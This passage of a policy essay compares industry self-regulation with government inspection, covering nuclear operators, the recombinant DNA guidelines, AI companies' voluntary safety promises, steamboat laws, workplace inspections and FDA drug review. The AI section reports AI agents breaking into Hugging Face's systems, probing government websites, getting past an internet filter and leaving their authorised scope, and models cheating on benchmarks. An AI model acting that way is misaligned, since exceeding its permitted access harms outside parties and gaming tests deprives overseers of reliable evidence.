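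Davis-Besse shows that a private inspector and a public one can miss the same danger, especially when both think well of the company. It doesn't show that INPO was useless, since nobody knows how many other faults its visits prevented. Unlike INPO, the NRC had the power to keep the plant closed, and it did so for two years before approving the restart in March 2004.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

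*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The request was not legally binding, but scientists appear to have respected it.

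In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Safe experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms.

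The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The moratorium had been self-regulation in the strict sense, but universities that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing their grants. NIH invited private companies to comply, but they were free to ignore the guidelines. Congress considered bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none of them. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University, halted the riskier experiments for several months and in 1977 made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city.

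The penalty was imposed in at least one case. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he later lost federal funding. The same penalty would not have affected a company scientist with no federal grant.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and NIH relaxed its guidelines starting in 1978 as scientists became more confident that most of the work was safe. The precautions may have worked, or the risk may have been small from the start.

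Critics object mainly to the question the scientists chose. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the Asilomar participants reduced a broad public issue to the risk that engineered organisms would accidentally escape from a laboratory. The participants set aside biological weapons and whether anyone should alter human genes, and they gave little thought to the deliberate release of engineered organisms. Scientists could claim the most expertise on laboratory safety, so the narrow question helped justify leaving the answer to them. People with no stake in the research might have asked first whether some of it should happen at all.

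Defenders of the meeting can fairly say that a few days were not enough to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering, and that it did produce rules laboratories could use. But this does not justify leaving the broader questions without a forum of their own. Berg himself doubted that the method would work everywhere. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, he advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to act early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

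### What made the difference

The nuclear operators had four advantages that the chemical makers mostly lacked. The table compares them with the biologists.

| Condition | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No: about 160 firms in 1996, with many more outside | Yes: 26 companies on 66 sites around 2010 | At first, until the technique spread |
| Shared fate | Yes for reputation, less so for pollution | Yes: one meltdown could threaten every plant | Yes: one accident could bring strict laws for all |
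| Members see one another's conduct | Barely: firms assessed themselves | Yes: visits by colleagues from other companies, and rankings | Partly: scientists publish results, but companies keep secrets |
| Credible public threat | Pollution laws, but no penalty for breaking the codes | Yes: the NRC can shut a plant | Yes for grant holders, weak for companies |

When an industry has few members, it is harder for one of them to leave the work to the others. But small numbers alone can't have been enough, because the nuclear industry also had few operators before Three Mile Island, and Rees found its safety practices in that period appalling.

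The shared fate of companies in an industry seems to be a better explanation of why self-regulation begins than of whether it succeeds. Nash observed that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. But firms with a bad shared reputation can try to improve their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox contrasted chemical makers with fishermen, who soon have nothing left to catch if they take too many fish. A chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly when the public blames the industry for it. Signing an industry code can even help a careless firm, because customers and neighbours find it harder to tell that firm apart from the others that signed.

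INPO and the original Responsible Care differed most in how much members could see of each other's operations. An INPO visitor could walk through a competitor's control room, but a chemical company's rivals saw only a form the company had filled in about itself. The same problem affects any promise that outsiders can't check, including AI companies' voluntary commitments. Scientists doing recombinant DNA research relied on openness to see each other's work, so they could see less of it as the research moved from universities into companies.

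*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides better evidence on surveillance and threats. The study followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and examined which of those that had promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and significantly less likely when they had a poor record of obeying the law. A scheme that relies on promises may therefore work worst for the firms that most need to change.

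Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment, which complicates the idea that a public threat makes self-regulation work. A firm that promises under threat may only want the threat to end, and may lose interest when it does. Close surveillance, by contrast, continues after the promise. The NRC's relationship with the nuclear operators fits this pattern fairly well, since the NRC was always present and did not have to threaten a plant before each INPO visit. Short and Toffel still wrote that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

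The four conditions come from very few cases, and INPO met all of them at once, so its record can't show which ones it needed. The oil industry offered a chance to find out after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, when a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create their own private safety body. But World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported that oil companies differed from nuclear operators in ways that would complicate copying INPO. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new organisation would add to strong federal regulation, not replace it, according to Claims Journal.

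## How well have AI companies kept their own safety promises?

Since 2023, the largest AI companies have made written safety promises to governments. No law required them to keep these promises and no official checked whether they did, so their record is a fair test of self-regulation in the strict sense. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

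On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

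The companies made eight promises. They would attack their own models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, and protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-made images and sound, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they would study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

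The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, so they didn't apply to new models from a company that stayed behind the leaders. In September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signing company's own best.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments secured another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These center on the *safety framework*, a document in which a developer says which dangers it will look for in its models, how it will assess them and what it will do about them.

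### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight promises, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each company on each question. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

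The average score was 53.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, Google at 76.7 percent and Microsoft at 73.3 percent. Apple scored lowest at 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because a company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. The scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no images or sound got full marks for labelling them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse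 material.

Comparing the promises is more informative than ranking the companies. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave a US testing body direct access to their models. The average score for guarding model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero, although some of the eleven mostly don't develop models. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar pattern, with better results on accidents than on pollution.

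The study can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, much of the good behaviour the study recorded may not have resulted from the promises.

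### The scorecards of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers from the United States, China and France. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so it has its own view of how strict a company should be. Seven researchers and governance experts judged the companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening human existence.

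The panel judged how good each company's practices were, not whether the company had kept its promises, so a firm that promised very little could keep every promise and still fail. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they took the last four places. Their grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, objected that the index did not suit how it develops them.

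The grades also do not certify how safely a model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out. A newer scorecard, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, tests this directly with 17 benchmarks. The startup Gray Swan launched it on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score without completing the task 0.8 percent of the time, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. A single grade for a company can hide large differences like these. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, though it has also developed safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models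 it tests.

### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

Some companies promised in their safety frameworks to stop development if a model became too dangerous, which would be very expensive. Anthropic pledged in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

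The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

A company may be right to argue that a less careful rival will take the lead if it stops alone, but it could have foreseen that when it made the pledge. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when outsiders most need the company to keep it. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these offers applied only if well-funded companies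 in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down later that year without such an agreement. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) got past an internet filter during training. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

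On 30 November, in the second part of an essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed another delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had planned to start *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in November for its next model, but put it off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the extra time to work on alignment and on securing the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

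These pauses are evidence of restraint, but they are hard to measure. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so its customers waited at most about seven weeks for a model to replace the one it shelved. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date for pretraining or could check when pretraining began. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to resume. Meanwhile, it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

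The same critic still believed that Anthropic had delayed something. The best outside evidence for the voluntary pause was the prospectus the company had already filed on 26 October, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month". The law required the prospectus to be accurate, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

When a company pledges in advance to stop under certain conditions, outsiders can object if it doesn't, but they have nothing to hold it to if it only decides at the time whether to pause. By the end of 2026, the developers had given up much of the restraint they had pledged in advance, though they had shown some by choosing to pause at the time.

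### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

Self-regulation also depends on companies noticing and reporting their own failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

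By this account, OpenAI was unaware of the problem during the first week and so was not hiding it. A duty to report could not have led it to disclose the problem sooner, though better monitoring might have. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

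The Future of Life Institute's index, whose evidence ended about five weeks before the attack, rated OpenAI highest for risk assessment. The institute praised the company's broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. That testing may well have been good, but a company can test thoroughly for dangerous abilities and still fail to contain the model it is testing.

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, so the public learned of this weeks or months later. It is unclear from the dates alone whether OpenAI was slow to detect the probing or slow to disclose it. OpenAI acted faster after the agent got past the internet filter on 20 September. It stopped the training run and published an account by 25 September. This is the best example of self-reporting among the three, because outsiders might never have noticed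 the incident.

Three cases can't show how often developers report their failures, because nobody can count the incidents that a company missed or kept quiet. A victim such as Hugging Face may discover an attack on its own systems, but there may be no outside witness when a model misbehaves inside the developer's systems.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary promises. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

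The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters.

| Layer | What the company promises | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking | Announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
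| Internal team | To make sure the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Some of the wording is weak. A company has until the end of December to announce a process for introducing controls, but the controls don't have to be running by then. In the statement, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

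Nothing in the Accord makes it enforceable, and it says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". A moral obligation also depends on new leaders honouring it, and Huang had resigned from Nvidia by 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Nvidia still took part in the December meeting.

AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had previously promised to. Still, the Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring an outside auditor and making particular directors responsible for acting on the findings. How independent that auditor will be is a separate question. The Accord is weaker on publicity than the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to publish information about their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Under the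 Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the particular company and let the public verify them. The December dates make the Accord more precise, but "robust" controls is still a vague term. The Accord also isn't fitted to each company, since Nvidia, a chipmaker, signed the same text as OpenAI. In August the government met with the leading companies about frontier models, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the resulting rulebook for developers was not public, so outsiders couldn't check whether a company followed it.

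The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warned that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. As in the chemical industry, antitrust law may make it hard for the companies to discipline a signatory that ignores the Accord.

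The Super Intelligence Force, a government group that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due at about the start of February 2027, just after the last of the Accord's deadlines. The report could cover whether each company has hired an auditor and whether each board committee has met, but these early facts would reveal little about how well the controls work.

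### Speed, flexibility and expertise

Defenders of voluntary promises point out that companies can agree on them much faster than Congress can pass a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. Zuckerberg presented the Accord as a start. Although companies can sign such promises quickly, the Accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing ceremony and cover steps that some of the companies said they were already taking.

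Promises are also more flexible than laws. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that promises let companies try different methods and use the same approach in countries with different legal systems. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the Accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including by inventing better safety measures. This flexibility is a good reason not to fix technical methods in law too early, but it also allowed four companies to weaken their pledges to pause when the pledges became inconvenient.

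Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. But OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI has an interest in the rules in such a framework, but here it concedes a limit to its own knowledge.

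Amodei offers a more ambitious defence, arguing that a responsible company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

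In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. By early December, OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of such evaluators, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. But Zvi also argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to build more powerful AI itself, and that even Anthropic's best practices are far from good enough.

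Other critics doubt that good intentions can withstand commercial pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, cited the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

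The law may already be influencing companies' voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The enforcement pyramid predicts this response, but the timing alone doesn't prove the deadlines caused it. Even the fuller frameworks sometimes lacked measurable danger thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who had the authority to stop a model.

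## Does government inspection make products safer, and what does it cost?

Voluntary promises are weak, but government inspection may not work better. Researchers have tested its effect by comparing accident rates before and after a new law, and by comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. Their evidence is strongest for well-understood dangers such as weak boilers and unsafe workplaces. For medicines, the main dispute is over how many good drugs government review delays or prevents.

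### Exploding steamboats

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that about 3,270 people died in American steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848. John G. Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that these deaths turned Americans' opposition to government interference in business into a demand for it. Mashaw found little evidence in *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008) that constitutional doubts had ever held Congress back. But he agreed with Burke that Congress had never before used its power over interstate commerce to regulate one industry so closely.

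In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Owners had to get each boat inspected once a year and its boilers every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, but the owner paid them five dollars for each inspection. The law didn't say what made a boiler fit for use or require a pressure test. Because boats travelled long distances, an owner could often choose the most lenient inspector along the route. An experiment in Gujarat, India, later found a similar problem with auditors whom factories chose and paid.

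The 1838 law also relied on the courts. Captains and engineers whose negligence killed someone could face a manslaughter charge, and an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. Prosecutors brought only 18 federal cases in the first ten years and won nine, and officials later reduced or cancelled the penalties in six of the nine. Injured passengers seldom sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. Insurers might have demanded safer boilers, but by 1842 they had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions.

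Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers in 1852. The new inspectors received a fixed salary, and owners' fees went to the Treasury. Inspectors had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could arrive without notice, order repairs, license engineers and pilots, and keep a boat out of service by refusing it a certificate. An owner who disliked a repair order could no longer get a more lenient one in another district. In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers.

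Official figures showed 1,571 deaths on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after, a fall of 80 percent. The earlier number came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated. In the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier number would still leave a fall of about 60 percent, but the later number came from inspectors, who had an interest in showing that their work succeeded.

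Congress also passed the law after an unusually deadly period. Seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in the previous eight months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Deaths would probably have fallen somewhat from that level even without the law.

The best evidence comes from *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), which corrects the records of explosions on the western rivers and compares them with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages calculated from the paper's yearly figures.

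| Period | Explosions per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1848–1852 | 8.2 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 |

The explosion rate fell by 72 percent after the 1852 law, but it had already fallen by more than 80 percent over the previous two decades. Langlois and colleagues therefore projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. In 1853 the actual rate was 77 percent below the projection. By 1860 it was only 42 percent below, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stayed low. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law, under which owners paid for inspections. The tougher inspections by salaried officials under the 1852 law probably reduced explosions substantially.

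Other changes around 1850 could explain part of the fall. Boats began to use pumps that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boats were docked, when most explosions happened. They also got better water gauges and stronger boiler ends. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers explode, drawing on experiments it had paid for in the 1830s. Langlois and colleagues suggested that this research may ultimately have improved safety more than the inspections did. Their paper is an unpublished first draft with only eight years of data after the law, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

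The inspectors could also only inspect the boats that the law covered, which left some dangers out of their reach. In 1853 the supervising inspectors asked Congress to require lights on all vessels, because unlit boats were causing collisions. Congress had not done so by 1860, when an unlit sailing vessel hit the passenger steamer *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan and 300 people died. According to Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, collisions killed 308 of the 487 people who died in steamboat accidents that year.

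### Random inspections in California

When an agency chooses at random whom to inspect, researchers can much more easily separate the effect of inspection from other changes. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections this way, which created a *natural experiment*, one that researchers didn't have to arrange. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

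The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison group, and their injury claims cost 26 percent less. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspections had no detectable effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the employers' ability to stay in business. A study of about 800 workplaces would probably have detected a large loss of jobs, but it could have missed a small one.

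*The evidence is in* quotes Brad Hammock, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, as saying it was no surprise that enforcement reduced injuries, because that was its purpose. But the study also showed that injuries fell without the large job losses that critics of workplace regulation often predict.

The total benefit of an inspection programme may be larger than 9.4 percent, because the threat of a visit may have led some uninspected workplaces to fix hazards in advance. The comparison measures only the effect of a visit beyond the effect of that threat, so it can't show how many injuries would happen if the agency didn't exist.

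Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a larger trial by the same three researchers, which covered federal inspections at workplaces with injury rates two to four times the American average. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), they reported that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, about 9 percent of the total. The two trials had similar results and are much stronger evidence than the steamboat figures.

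Both trials, however, studied dangers that inspectors already understood. An inspector knows that a saw needs a guard, can see whether it has one, and can order the employer to fit it. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a new product whose dangers nobody has yet identified. Injuries are also common enough to count, but a study of 818 workplaces could not show whether inspection prevents a disaster that strikes one workplace in ten thousand. The California firms each operated a single plant, according to Harvard's summary of the study (2012), so the results may not apply to large companies with many sites.

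### How American medicines came to need approval

Medicines are a closer comparison for new technology, because the government must judge a product before most of its effects are known. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but no law required it to test whether the mixture was safe, and it did not. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

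Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA normally had 60 days to object, and could extend this to 180. If it did not object in that time, the company could start selling the drug without the FDA's explicit approval.

Thalidomide tested this system. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed it as a sedative and for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. When the link to birth defects became known in late 1961, the company still couldn't sell the drug in the United States, but it had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for loosely supervised trials. Those samples harmed some American children,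 though far fewer than the drug harmed in Europe.

Supporters of the FDA often treat thalidomide as proof that strict review works. Critics point out that the FDA had not rejected the drug. The Cato Institute (2024), an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that the agency would probably have approved it eventually, given the tests of the time. It also cites two drug researchers who thought that even the stricter law Congress passed afterwards would not have kept thalidomide off the market. This is a fair correction, but Kelsey's questions still protected American families by delaying approval until evidence arrived from countries where the drug was already on sale. The delay would have been less useful if no other country had used the drug and nobody had been running better tests.

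In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval. A company now had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug, and had to prove through well-controlled studies that it was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, because thalidomide did work as a sedative and the 1938 law already covered safety.

### Peltzman and the missing drugs

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted an average of 42 *new chemical entities* (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, he built a model that closely matched the number of new drugs before 1962. The model predicted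 about 41 a year after 1962, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the agency. Peltzman therefore blamed the law for nearly all of the fall.

He then calculated that patients lost much more from effective drugs that never appeared than they saved by no longer buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the law harmed patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that development costs had doubled and that he had also found no fall in the share of new drugs that didn't work, even though reducing that share was the law's main aim.

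Other researchers found the same slowdown, which critics called the *drug lag*. According to a Cato Institute paper, developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. Some of the increase in cost came from inflation and more complicated science rather than regulation. Some smaller American companies stopped developing new drugs.

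The FDA's defenders replied that researchers had already made the easiest discoveries. If so, the number of new drugs should have fallen by about as much in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules at the time. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and roughly threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation caused a substantial part of the American slowdown, whereas Peltzman's model implied that it caused nearly all of it.

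Peltzman's method also has trouble separating the effects of the law from those of the scandal that led to it. Thalidomide gave drug companies reason to test more carefully and doctors reason to distrust new products, whatever Congress did. The steamboat figures have the same problem, since Congress was responding to a disaster in both cases.

A count of new drugs also leaves out what patients learn about the drugs they already take. The 1962 law required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938 worked. By 1984 it had reviewed 3,443 products and judged 1,051 of them ineffective. Patients had been paying for drugs that did not work, and some had probably gone without a treatment that would have helped. The review shows that doctors and competition had failed to remove many ineffective drugs from the market, though it does not overturn Peltzman's conclusion about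 new drugs.

Policy makers were slow to take up Peltzman's findings. An essay in the Cato Institute's online archive described the response to attempts to evaluate the law as "exceedingly chilly". Officials had an obvious reason to prefer delaying approvals. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, newspapers can show the victims and Congress can question the reviewer, but people who die because it delayed a good drug usually never know that the drug could have saved them.

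### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, on the condition that the agency meet review deadlines. Review times roughly halved over the following decade. Researchers could therefore study the harm caused by delay while the approval requirement stayed in place.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster FDA review had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by giving them earlier access to drugs. They estimated that drugs approved in the period studied and later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. Even if faster review was to blame for all of that loss, its benefits were at least twice the harm on these figures.

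However, the deadlines may have reduced safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. Reviewers rushing the last part of their work could explain this. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal, so the finding is less certain than the overall gain from faster review. Hiring more reviewers can shorten a queue without lowering the standard of review, but a deadline without more staff may lower it.

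Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* studied two more recent cases. When the government made it easier for manufacturers to sell *generic drugs*, which are copies of existing medicines, more of them entered the market and prices fell. He estimated that this discouraged some innovation, but that patients gained more than they lost. The faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had far larger benefits, because a delay that does little harm with an ordinary medicine can lead to many deaths during a pandemic.

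### False approvals and false delays

Any review can mistakenly let a dangerous product through (a *false approval*) or hold up a safe one (a *false delay*). Stricter review usually reduces false approvals but increases false delays.

Suppose companies submit 100 products for government inspection, and 10 are dangerous. If inspectors stop 80 percent of the dangerous products and wrongly delay 10 percent of the safe ones, they stop 8 dangerous products, miss 2, and delay 9 safe ones.

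The review delays 9 safe products to stop 8 dangerous ones, but counting mistakes isn't enough to judge it, because delaying a safe product and releasing a dangerous one rarely do equal harm. If each dangerous product would do harm *H* and each delay of a safe one does harm *D*, the review is worth having when 8*H* is greater than 9*D*, meaning that a dangerous product does more than 1.125 times as much harm as a delay.

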